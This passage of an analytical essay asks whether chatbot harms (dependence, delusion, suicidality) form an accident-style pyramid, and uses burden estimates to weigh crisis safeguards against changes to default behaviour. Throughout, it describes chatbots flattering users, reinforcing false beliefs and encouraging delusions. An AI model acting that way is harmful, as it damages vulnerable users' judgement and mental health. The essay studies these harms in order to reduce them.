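In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He concluded that preventing minor accidents would also prevent major ones. In 1966 Frank Bird published a new ratio, based on about 1.75 million accident reports, of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The idea has spread to medicine. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, notes that people call Heinrich's ratio a law although it was only an estimate.

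Nobody can check that estimate. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original research and failed. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book told him that he had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents from edition to edition without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were similar, and in the third they all involved the same person. He didn't mention a study of over 5,000 cases until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. By Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of these would have been accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded. Manuele doubts that a database of these cases existed.

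People also misread the top of the triangle, which represents a major injury, as a death. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as major, which included almost anything that needed more than first aid.

The ratio varies widely with the type of accident. Manuele notes that applying the overall ratio to a fall from the tenth floor would give the worker ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt. In confined spaces, there are only about 1.2 minor injuries for every serious injury or death. An overall ratio averages very different hazards, so it changes when their mix changes.

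Minor and major injuries do not always fall at the same rate either. Between 1999 and 2003, the percentage fall in American workers' compensation claims worth less than $2,000 was about three times that for claims worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times that for claims above $50,000. A weaker version of Heinrich's idea has better support. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) covered more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. But the results formed a triangle only under some definitions of severity. Dangerous workplaces also tend to have more accidents of every kind, so the link does not show that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths.

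Heinrich's conclusion depends on the common cause hypothesis, which holds that minor and major accidents have the same causes. The 1980 revision of his book rejected it, because the causes of frequent accidents need not be the causes of severe ones. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of 21 possible causes, only three (training, procedures and knowledge-based errors) differed significantly between injuries, damage and near misses. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found matching patterns of causes when Dutch trains passed signals at danger. Both results favour the hypothesis, but small samples can easily miss differences. If a cause featured in 10% of near misses and 20% of injuries, a test with 80 incidents at each level would miss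 the difference more than half the time.

The comparison with chatbots is also limited because a near miss and a fatal accident are separate events, whereas a person who is mildly dependent on a chatbot can become severely dependent. Mild and severe chatbot harm could therefore be connected through shared causes, progression in the same person, both or neither.

### Four possible shapes

The harm pyramid is different from the surveillance pyramid, which describes reporting losses. Those losses can make the harm pyramid look upside down. In the earlier example, health records captured 36% of severe cases and about 1.2% of subclinical ones. If there were ten subclinical cases for every severe one, the records would still contain almost three severe cases for every subclinical one.

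Chatbot harm could plausibly take any of these shapes:

| Shape | Who is harmed | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and tapering | Many users mildly, fewer moderately and very few severely | Numbers fall with severity, and some mild cases get worse |
| Narrow | A vulnerable minority, at every level of severity | Most users are unharmed, and the same few people account for most cases |
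| Several pyramids | Mostly different people for dependence, delusion and suicidality | Each harm has its own ratios, course and risk factors |
| Broad base, unconnected top | Many users mildly, and a few severely for other reasons | Numbers fall with severity, but mild cases are no more likely than other users to become severe |

### What the Claude ratings suggest

The most detailed figures by severity are Anthropic's rates of potential harm and risk factors in Claude conversations. Dividing each rate by the severe rate on the same scale gives the number of milder conversations for every severe one:

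| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Action distortion potential | 128 | 53 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Attachment | 8 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Reliance and dependency | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Authority projection | 22 | 0.5 | 1 |

Conversations become rarer as severity increases on every scale except authority projection, where role-play may have inflated the severe count. But the number of mild conversations per severe one ranges from 7.5 to 128, so no single multiplier can be used to estimate mild cases from severe ones.

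The ratios also depend heavily on where the team drew the lines between mild, moderate and severe. If a tenth of the conversations with moderate action distortion potential had counted as severe, the ratio of mild to severe would have fallen from 128 to about 20. The ratios also count conversations, not people, so the 22 mild conversations and one severe one in the top row could come from 23 users or from one user who had 23 conversations that week. The taper is therefore compatible with either a narrow pyramid or a broad one.

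### Is harm confined to vulnerable people?

Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion generally rose with users' vulnerability and with their attachment to, reliance on and deference to the AI, as did how often that potential led to signs of actual harm. Signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with attachment and deference. This is what we would expect if the pyramid were narrow, but it does not mean that most harm happens to vulnerable people.

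About 31,000 of the conversations, or 2.1%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. If signs of actual harm were ten times as common in these as in the rest, the other 97.9% would still contain more than four fifths of the cases. They would have to be 47 times as common for the vulnerable users' conversations to contain half the cases. It is also unclear whether vulnerability led to harm or resulted from it, because the model rated both from the same conversation. For example, someone who has just ended a marriage over a false belief would look vulnerable because of the harm.

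Heavy reliance also occurs among people who are not isolated. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. In most of the others, the user had some support but with gaps, and in a few the user had plenty.

Accounts of severe harm also fit a pyramid in which harm is more common among vulnerable people but extends well beyond them. Morrin and colleagues recorded a previous mental illness in 32.4% of the 185 accounts sent to a support group. That figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7% reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Mental illness may well raise the risk, but nearly half of this group reported none.

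### One pyramid or several?

Different harms seem to develop differently. In most of the Claude conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem escalated during the conversation. Users who handed over moral judgements or decisions usually came back with the next question without giving up more control. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. Many who had sent a message drafted by Claude regretted it immediately.

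The support group's accounts also suggest that delusion is not simply the most severe form of dependence. Raters found delusions in 102 of the accounts but compulsive use in only about 24 and suicidal thoughts in 11. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but it appeared in only a fifth of the accounts. These counts are minimums, since people leave things out, but the gap is wide enough that a single progression from attachment to psychosis is unlikely.

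Several overlapping pyramids therefore fit the evidence better than one. OpenAI could test this by measuring how much its groups of users with signs of attachment, suicidal planning and psychosis overlap. If most users in one group were also in another, a single pyramid would be more plausible.

### The missing middle

People who have lost a job, a relationship or months of sleep fall between the lonely user and the hospital patient in severity of harm. Surveys and news reports have seldom covered such losses.

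About 105 of the 185 volunteered accounts described isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 31 the loss of a job and four a suicide. These numbers reflect who chose to write and what the form asked, so their pyramid shape may not hold for users in general. A support group for bereaved families, for example, would have collected mostly deaths. One person can also appear in several of the counts.

A survey could measure the middle of the pyramid directly. If 1% of regular users had lost a job or a relationship at least partly because of a chatbot, a survey of 2,000 users would include about 20 of them. That is enough for a rough estimate if follow-up questions screen out careless answers.

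### Does mild harm become severe?

Even perfect counts of mild, moderate and severe cases could not show whether milder cases lead to more severe ones. Two groups of users could each have 100 new mild cases and one new severe case a week, with every case lasting ten weeks. A single survey would find about 1,000 mild cases and 10 severe ones in either group, even if all the severe cases in the first group began as mild ones and all those in the second occurred in people who had been well the week before. Preventing mild harm would then eliminate severe harm in the first group but have no effect on it in the second.

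How long cases last also affects the shape. If mild spells lasted two weeks and severe ones lasted 40, and both began equally often, a survey would show 20 severe cases for every mild one.

Trends over time are weak evidence that actual harm was not a fixed fraction of potential harm. In the conversations that Claude users chose to rate, the potential for distortion rose until the data ended in November 2025, while signs that users had adopted false beliefs peaked at about 1% in August and then partly declined. Changes in who rated conversations could have affected both trends.

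Subclinical depression can progress to major depression, but this explains only some cases of major depression. Zhang, Peng and colleagues' figures put subclinical depression at about 11% of people, with three times the usual risk of major depression. At those rates, only about 27% of new cases of major depression would arise among people who already had the subclinical form when a study began. Subclinical harm from chatbots could likewise progress to severe harm in some people but account for only a minority of severe cases.

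To test whether mild harm progresses, researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly and compare users who started with mild harm to similar users who started without it. If 0.3% of those with mild harm and 0.1% of those without it developed severe harm over a year, the study would need about 7,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome were moderate harm, at rates of 3% and 1%, it would need only about 760 in each group. It therefore makes sense to study progression from mild to moderate harm first, although this would not prove that moderate cases become severe.

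The measurements would also have to be frequent. In Morrin and colleagues' accounts, people had typically used a chatbot for about a year, which leaves time to observe early signs. But the man who believed he had invented a mathematical formula deteriorated within three weeks, so surveys four months apart could have missed every stage. Companies could label the same accounts each week, but would have to allow for classifier errors. In the Claude study, the model's ratings exactly matched a person's only 74% of the time, so many apparent moves from mild to moderate would be mistakes.

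Even if mild cases did get worse more often, an earlier problem such as isolation might be causing both stages. Experiments can help separate these explanations. Suppose a company made its chatbot challenge unsupported beliefs for a random half of its users, and both mild false beliefs and delusions became less common in that half. This would suggest that the two share a cause, but it wouldn't show that the mild beliefs led to the delusions.

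A sharper test would treat only mild harm. Researchers could recruit people with mild harm, offer a random half of them help with sleeping better and seeing friends, and count how many in each half got worse. If the help cut the share who reached moderate harm within a year from 3% to 1.5%, a trial with about 1,500 people in each half would probably detect the difference. If mild harm fell sharply but more serious harm did not, that would suggest the two are unconnected.

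## What would the pyramid's shape imply for priorities?

Nobody yet knows the shape of the pyramid for chatbot harm, but companies, regulators and health services already have to decide where to spend money. If a few severe cases account for most of the harm, crisis care should come first. If most of it is mild harm to millions of users, changing how chatbots behave with everyone may do more good. Health researchers compare rare, severe conditions with common, mild ones by estimating the total burden of each.

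### The burden calculation

For harm that does not kill, the calculation multiplies four numbers:

burden = people affected × severity weight × duration in years × attributable share

The severity weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The attributable share leaves out harm that would have occurred anyway. The result is in weighted years, each equivalent to the loss of one year of full health. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they describe one year's cases:

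| | People | Weight | Duration | Attributable share | Weighted years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 10,000 | 0.6 | Half a year | 100% | 3,000 |
| Mild harm, if chatbots caused all of it | 2,000,000 | 0.02 | A quarter of a year | 100% | 10,000 |
| Mild harm, if chatbots caused a fifth of it | 2,000,000 | 0.02 | A quarter of a year | 20% | 2,000 |

Mild harm adds up to more than three times as much as severe harm if chatbots caused all of the mild harm, but only two thirds as much if they caused a fifth of it. The totals are equal if chatbots caused 30%. The ranking therefore depends on the share of lasting mild harm that chatbots caused. Nobody has a figure for that share, and it is probably the term that researchers have measured least.

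Common conditions sometimes cause more total harm than much more severe ones. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026), part of the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that anxiety disorders affected 470 million people in 2023 and accounted for 55.4 million weighted years, while schizophrenia affected 26.9 million people and accounted for 17.0 million. The average case of schizophrenia accounted for about five times as many weighted years as the average case of anxiety, but more than 17 times as many people had anxiety. These estimates include only diagnosable disorders, but Zhang and colleagues note in their review of subthreshold depression that it places a greater burden on health services than major depression does, because it is more common.

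A full comparison also has to include deaths. The Global Burden of Disease study counts each death as the number of years the person could otherwise have expected to live. If 100 of the people in the example died and each lost 50 years, that would add 5,000 weighted years, more than all the non-fatal severe harm. The study classifies suicide separately from mental disorders, so anyone who used its categories would have to add chatbot-related suicides to the mental disorder total.

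The ranking can also depend on whether we consider individual patients or the whole population. *Non-fatal disease burden for subtypes of depressive disorder* (Biesheuvel-Leliefeld, Kok and colleagues, 2016) used interviews with 6,646 Dutch adults. Over a year, people in their first episode of depression lost 0.111 weighted years each, and people with recurrent depression lost 0.078, partly because their episodes were shorter. But recurrent depression was about twice as common, so it accounted for more lost years across the population (2,782 weighted years per million people, compared with 1,882). A clinician and a health minister could therefore reasonably set different priorities from the same data.

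### Where the weights come from

Severity weights come from surveys of the public. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled answers from about 61,000 people, who read short descriptions of two hypothetical people and said which one was healthier. The more respondents agree on an answer, the further apart the two conditions are in severity. The 2010 round of the study gave mild anxiety disorder a weight of 0.03 and a severe episode of depression 0.655, so the invented weights of 0.02 and 0.6 are at least plausible.

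The wording of a condition's description can greatly change its weight. When the researchers added the psychological effects of social isolation to their description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Isolation is also a central part of subclinical harm from chatbots. If a similar change in wording raised the weight for mild harm from 0.02 to 0.13, mild harm would account for 13,000 weighted years even if chatbots caused only a fifth of it.

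The length of the illness seems to matter less to these judgements. Respondents ranked conditions in almost the same order whether they imagined them lasting a week or a lifetime, which supports treating weight and duration as separate terms. However, the surveys cover health rather than wellbeing as a whole, so someone who has lost touch with friends but feels fine might get a weight close to zero.

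### Many people at small risk

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but they had about half of the children with the condition because they accounted for so many births. Mothers aged 40 and over had roughly 20 to 50 times the risk, but only 13% of the cases.

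Slightly lowering everyone's risk can therefore prevent more cases than protecting only the people at highest risk. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* explains that Rose considered this population approach more radical, and the high-risk approach "palliative and temporary". His prevention paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing very little for each person in it. For example, a less flattering chatbot might prevent thousands of cases of harm without most users noticing any benefit.

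A small shift in the average can have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose distress among users follows a bell curve, and the 5% with the highest scores count as cases. If everyone's distress rises by 0.06 standard deviations, about 5.65% of users will be above the same cut-off, which adds about 6,500 cases per million users. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of this size in emotional health between the groups they assigned to emotional and political topics.

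At a more extreme cut-off, the same shift adds fewer cases but produces a larger percentage increase. A group that made up 0.1% of users would grow to about 0.12%, an increase of more than a fifth. A trial that finds no average effect can still be consistent with many extra cases. In Kirk and colleagues' comparison of friendly and formal chatbots, the confidence interval reached 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and a harmful shift of that size would add about 5,400 cases per million at the 5% cut-off.

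These calculations assume that everyone shifts by the same amount. If an average change of 0.06 comes from a large change in a few people, the number of new cases could be quite different, and finding those people might work better than changing everyone's chatbot.

A measure that applies to everyone also has to be very safe. Rose described a cholesterol-lowering drug that seemed to have killed more people than it saved in a trial, even though it caused fatal complications in only about one person in 1,000 per year. He was more willing to presume a measure was safe if it removed a harmful exposure than if it added a new protection. By that reasoning, making chatbots less sycophantic needs less proof of safety than adding a wellbeing exercise to every conversation.

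### The dispute over gambling

Gambling researchers have already calculated how much of a behavioural harm falls on people with mild problems. They sort gamblers into risk groups by questionnaire and multiply the number of people in each group by a severity weight. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, give the weights for the Australian state of Victoria, and GambleAware (2020) gives the totals:

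| Group | Weight | Weighted years lost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 49,173 | 50% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 33,788 | 35% |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 14,916 | 15% |

The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* presented these shares as evidence that most of the harm occurs outside problem gambling. Victorians lost a further 20,820 weighted years to other people's gambling. The invented chatbot example has no row for harm to people other than the user, although partners and relatives can also suffer.

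In a later survey, the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation found a different split, with problem gamblers experiencing 30% of all gambling harm, and 49% when it counted only four severe kinds. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, also found that lower-risk groups had most of the harms but problem gamblers had the most severe ones. It suggests scoring severity instead of counting harms, since a count treats shame and homelessness as equal.

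Delfabbro and King questioned in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* whether the paradox applies to gambling. They were concerned that researchers can always confirm it by setting the threshold for harm low enough. A later analysis of 554 gamblers by Delfabbro's team found that each group's share of the harm depended greatly on the threshold. Browne and colleagues reply that researchers should measure how much wellbeing each person has lost instead of dividing people into "harmed" and "not harmed".

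This handles the problem of thresholds well, but it does not establish cause. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet separated the burden of gambling from the burden of conditions that often accompany it, such as alcohol abuse. If low-risk gamblers also drink more than other people, some of the 50% is due to alcohol. Loneliness and depression could inflate estimates of mild chatbot harm in the same way.

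### A response for each shape

| Assumed shape | Matching response | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and tapering | Change default behaviour for all users | Many people lose something they valued, and the few at high risk get too little help |
| Narrow | Find and help the vulnerable few | People who never looked vulnerable get no help |
| Several pyramids | Run separate programmes for dependence, delusion and suicidality | Programmes duplicate work, and people with several problems fall between them |
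| Broad base, unconnected top | Put crisis safeguards first | Untreated mild cases keep turning into new crises |

A change in default behaviour might mean less flattery, fewer claims to have feelings or fewer attempts to prolong a conversation. It reaches people whom no classifier would flag, but it also affects everyone who was benefiting from the old behaviour. Suppose a less warm chatbot eliminated all the attributable mild harm in the example, totalling 2,000 weighted years, but took some comfort away from ten million other users. If that loss had a weight of 0.001 and lasted a quarter of a year, it would amount to 2,500 weighted years, and the change would do more harm than good.

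If harm is confined to a few vulnerable people, detecting them would spare everyone else this burden. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that harm is concentrated in this way. In its tests, chatbots behaved worse with simulated users who had mental health vulnerabilities than with simulated healthy adults with the same six kinds of intent. The tests measured only potential harm, and real users may respond differently. The results also suggest that a company could protect many vulnerable people by correcting the chatbot's behaviour, without having to identify them.

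Even when detection works, it requires a company to monitor private conversations, and for rare conditions the company will often contact people who are not in trouble. If harm is widespread, detection will also miss most cases.

It matters whether a programme looks for people who are vulnerable or people who already have mild symptoms. Skinner, Occhipinti and colleagues (2023), in *Population-level effectiveness of alternative approaches to preventing mental disorders*, modelled Australians aged 12 to 24, of whom 7.80% had a mental disorder. They used effect sizes from trials to compare three approaches:

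| Who gets help | Average reduction in individual risk | Share with a disorder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21% | 6.55% |
| Vulnerable young people without symptoms | 44% | 7.17% |
| Young people with mild symptoms | 31% | 5.93% |

Helping vulnerable people had the largest effect per person but the smallest effect on the population. Strong risk factors are rare, and common ones raise risk only modestly, so any vulnerable group contains only a limited share of future cases. Helping people with mild symptoms worked best, which challenges Rose's preference for the population approach.

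However, the model assumes that everyone develops mild symptoms before a full disorder, and that the programme can reach everyone with mild symptoms. If it reached only half of these people, the share with a disorder would fall only to about 6.9%, and helping everyone would work better. If severe chatbot harm mostly affects people who had no mild harm beforehand, treating mild harm would barely reduce severe harm.

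In that case, crisis safeguards should come first. These might include recognising suicidal intent, refusing to support a plan and connecting the user with a person who can help. Ending the conversation is riskier. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer based on a workshop, points out that cutting off a user in crisis may itself cause harm by abandoning them. If mild harm does progress, the safeguards will keep responding to crises that earlier changes could have prevented.

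Separate programmes make sense if dependence, delusion and suicidality develop differently. Encouraging someone to see friends may help with dependence but do little for a delusion. A chatbot that firmly challenges a false belief may need a gentler approach with a suicidal user. But if the same people have all three problems, one clinician or support line would serve them better than three.

These responses can be combined, and Rose expected many diseases to need both of his approaches. Reducing sycophancy and improving crisis responses look like the safest pair while the pyramid's shape is unknown. Reducing sycophancy could reduce false beliefs at every level of severity without anyone having to identify the affected users, and better crisis responses help people in danger regardless of how they got there.

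### Should we add up mild harms at all?

In the example, each severe case counts as 0.3 weighted years lost and each mild case as 0.005. Preventing 60 mild cases is then worth as much as preventing one severe case, and preventing 10,000 is worth as much as saving a person with 50 years to live. Many people would reject such trade-offs. They might argue that nobody in the larger group has a complaint anywhere near as serious as that of the person facing psychosis or death, and that small complaints from different people do not add up to a large one.

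Anyone who holds this view consistently will put severe harm first whatever the totals. But refusing to add up mild harms is hard to defend, because societies routinely accept small risks of death for modest benefits to millions, as with road traffic. A compromise is to give severe harm extra weight, for example by counting each weighted year of it double, which would bring its total to 6,000 weighted years. Severe harm would still come second if chatbots caused all the mild harm, but would come first by a wide margin if they caused a fifth of it. Even people who care only about severe harm have a reason to prevent mild harm if mild harm progresses to severe harm.

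Another objection is that counting mild harm medicalises ordinary life. People often stay up too late, neglect a friend or regret how they spent an evening, and a questionnaire can count any of these as a symptom. Critics made the same complaint about gambling questionnaires, which included items such as reduced savings. Browne and colleagues report that people who ticked even one of the disputed items had lower wellbeing and more distress on average, while gamblers who reported no harm were no different from non-gamblers. This suggests that the items detect something real, although it does not show that gambling caused it.

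A similar test would answer much of the objection for chatbots. If people who report a mild problem are doing as well as similar people who do not report it, the problem should get a weight of zero. Researchers can also measure a loss of wellbeing without calling anyone ill or offering treatment, and changing a chatbot's default behaviour would do neither.

Benefits also complicate the total. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which argues that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs, also cites users who reported greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Suppose chatbots caused a fifth of the mild harm in the example but spared another 500,000 people loneliness that was as severe and lasted as long. The benefit would be 2,500 weighted years and the mild harm 2,000, for a net gain of 500.

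Subtracting harms from benefits does not settle the moral question of whether one person's gain can offset another's loss. Offsetting is easier to justify when everyone faces the same odds and knows them, as when patients accept a medicine's side effects for the chance of a cure. It is much harder to justify when the company can predict who will lose. Easing a widower's loneliness does not compensate a teenager whose delusions the same chatbot encouraged. Offsetting also matters less when a company can remove the harm and keep the benefit, because the only relevant benefits are then those that a proposed change would take away.

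The same person can feel better early in their chatbot use and become unwell later. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Her mood improved at first. Over about a year, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she became convinced that her husband was secretly writing the replies. She recovered over several weeks of treatment. Treuer and Incze do not claim that the chatbot caused her psychosis, but a survey in the early months would have counted her among the people the chatbot had helped.

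### Which measurement would change the decision?

Some existing rankings of AI harms cannot help with this choice. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) compares ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm but not psychological harm, across 1,498 incidents in a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The database also rates severity in ordered categories. These require no invented weight such as 0.02, but they do not show how many minor cases equal one severe case.

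Several terms in the burden calculation are fairly easy to improve. Researchers could set severity weights within months by running a survey, and they could count the people affected with a large screening survey. Estimating the attributable share requires experiments or follow-up with comparison groups, and a change in that share alone can reverse the ranking. In the invented example, raising it from 20% to 100% adds 8,000 weighted years.

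Whether mild harm becomes severe would have a smaller effect on these totals. Suppose that 0.3% of people with mild harm become severely affected within a year, compared with 0.1% of similar people without it, and that mild harm causes the difference. If chatbots caused 400,000 of the two million mild cases, preventing those cases would also prevent 800 severe ones, worth 240 weighted years. The progression rate would matter more to someone who cares only about severe harm.

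Until better data exist, expert judgement could supply a provisional range for the attributable share. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026), in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, asked about 150 experts to judge how much of various diseases came from food, and carried the experts' uncertainty through to the final figures. They estimated the burden for 2021 at 57.1 million weighted years, with a range of 39.4 to 81.1 million. If experts put the attributable share of mild chatbot harm between 10% and 50%, its burden in the example would be between 1,000 and 5,000 weighted years. Severe harm, at 3,000, would fall in the middle of that range, so expert opinion alone could not establish which burden is larger.

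The value of a better measurement depends on the decision it could change. Suppose a company can afford only one of two interventions. Crisis safeguards would prevent 20% of the severe harm, saving 600 weighted years annually. A change in default behaviour would prevent 10% of the mild harm attributable to chatbots, saving 1,000 if chatbots caused all the mild harm and 200 if they caused a fifth of it. If the company thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, each intervention has an expected saving of 600. A study that revealed the true share would let the company choose the better intervention in either case, raising the expected saving to 800.

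The study would therefore be worth 200 weighted years a year. But if the company did nothing while it waited a year for the result, it would lose 600 weighted years, which would take three years of better decisions to recover. It would do better to introduce the crisis safeguards immediately, since they may also prevent deaths, and meanwhile test the new default behaviour on a random group of users. The company could then decide whether to extend the change to everyone based on how much mild harm it prevents and what benefits it removes.
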